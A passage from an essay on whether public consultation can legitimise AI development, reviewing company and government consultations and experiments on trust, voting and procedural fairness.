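In January 2024, OpenAI said it would set up a team to build public input into its systems. In August 2025, it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged. The public influenced some of the rules, but OpenAI chose the subject, paid for the survey and decided which objections to accept.

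In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules they favoured. It later added one principle from the exercise, about people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude.

Governments have also consulted people about AI. In early 2024, Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to recommend European Union policy on it. That March, Taiwan's digital ministry texted random phone numbers and assembled about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Within months, the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. This is the clearest case of a consultation on AI that preceded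 a binding decision, though fraud was so unpopular that legislators might well have acted without the consultation.

The company consultations fit Lazar and Pascal's complaint, because none asked participants whether the company should release the system at all or train a more powerful one. GM Nation? at least asked people the equivalent question, though the government didn't have to follow their answer.

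### A company that listens to its customers

Even a modest promise to listen can make people trust a company more. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a vignette experiment with 600 people recruited through Telegram groups in Singapore in February 2024. Each participant read 40 short descriptions of imaginary AI companies and graded how much they trusted each one. The descriptions varied in five traits: the company's attitude to society, the standards it followed, the data it used, how well its technology coped with complex situations, and how much it explained. Each trait had three versions, giving 243 possible companies. The main analysis left out the first 13 descriptions each participant graded, treating them as practice.

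Two versions of the first trait describe a company that "envisions the benefits of its technology for society", and they differ only in whether the company uses customer feedback to guide development. Compared with a company that did neither, the one that used feedback scored 1.524 points higher and the one that didn't scored 0.689 points higher, so using customer feedback added 0.835 points.

Prissé and colleagues don't state the range of the grades, so the best way to judge 0.835 is to compare it with the other effects.

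| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Full explanations of how the AI works instead of none | +1.82 |
| Some explanations instead of none | +0.87 |
| Uses customer feedback instead of ignoring it | +0.84 |
| International standards instead of the company's own | +0.62 |
| AI copes with many complex situations instead of only standard ones | +0.14 |

Listening to customers increased trust about six times as much as better technology did, and somewhat more than following international standards did. It also had a larger effect when the company gave full explanations. A company with both these explanations and the best attitude to society scored about 0.4 points more than the separate effects would predict. Participants may have been readier to believe that a company listened if it was also open about its product.

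The wording probably exaggerates the effect. The study contrasted a company that listens with one that "does not take feedback from the customer into account", which no real company would say about itself. If the second description had not mentioned feedback, many readers would have assumed that the company listened a little, and the gap would have been smaller. The effect was larger in the practice round, at 1.16 points, so people's first reactions were stronger than their later ones. The participants were also young, with an average age of 32, and probably included many students.

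The experiment measured trust in the company, not support for its technology. In the experiment that compared a sheriff with the FBI, the difference in trust was nearly four times the difference in support. If customer feedback works the same way, it would improve a company's reputation much more than it would increase public acceptance of AI.

Customer feedback also differs from public authorisation in who takes part. Most American adults don't use ChatGPT, so a vote of OpenAI's customers would leave them out, along with many people elsewhere who would share the danger. Customers are also likely to see more benefit in the product than people who have chosen not to buy it, so they may be more willing to let AI go ahead.

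Even if every adult were a customer and most of them objected to the next system, the company could listen to them and still build it unless a law or a binding vote prevented it.

### Do people accept a decision they lost?

A better test of the second effect compares different ways of making a real decision. The economist Benjamin Olken published one in 2010. He studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local projects, such as roads or wells, and randomly assigned them to decide either at meetings of village representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to largely the same projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied, expected more benefit from the projects and were more willing to contribute to them. Because the projects were so similar, the vote itself must explain most of the difference in villagers' attitudes.

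Olken's result supports the case for asking the public to authorise AI, but it is evidence for giving people a vote, which is more than a company offers when it invites comments. The villagers were also choosing among useful projects, so one who wanted a well and got a road still gained something. Someone who opposes superhuman AI may think that losing the vote could lead to their death.

In a large set of experiments, the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues (2019) found that people accepted decisions more readily when they thought the procedure was fair, but that whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. Austria's supporters of nuclear power, for example, spent years trying to reverse the result of the referendum they had lost. A fair vote on AI would probably leave many of the losers unhappy, and at best it would remove one complaint for some of them.

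### Accepting what one could not refuse

People may value being heard even when it changes nothing. In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task with a target to reach. Some students had no say in the target, others gave their opinion before the experimenter set it, and a third group could comment only after the experimenter had announced it. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than those who had no say did.

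This result suggests a company could make a release seem fairer by consulting people after it had already decided. The students wanted both respect and influence over the target, and the public may want both too. The result would worry Wynne, because it shows how an institution can gain approval without giving up any control. Anyone who believes an imposed risk requires authorisation would say the students' feelings of fairness don't settle whether the decision was legitimate.

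Asking for people's views without acting on them is riskier for a government or company than for a psychologist. A student who comments on a target in private has no public recommendation to compare with the result, whereas everyone can see what a citizens' assembly recommended and whether anyone followed it. In a 2022 survey experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere told 3,102 Belgians about a political decision that elected representatives had made either in the usual way or after asking a panel of citizens for advice. Compared with the usual way, consulting a panel raised support for the political system if the government adopted the panel's recommendations and lowered it if the government rejected them.

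An organiser who cares only about acceptance therefore has to consider how likely it is to follow the advice. Suppose that asking the public raises acceptance by 10 points if the organiser follows the advice and lowers it by 15 points if the organiser ignores it. If the organiser follows the advice with probability q, the expected change is 10q − 15(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 60%. A company that has already promised investors a release date is unlikely to reach 60% if it asks the public whether to go ahead. It could easily do so if it asked about its chatbot's tone of voice, which may be one reason companies have mostly asked how their systems should behave.
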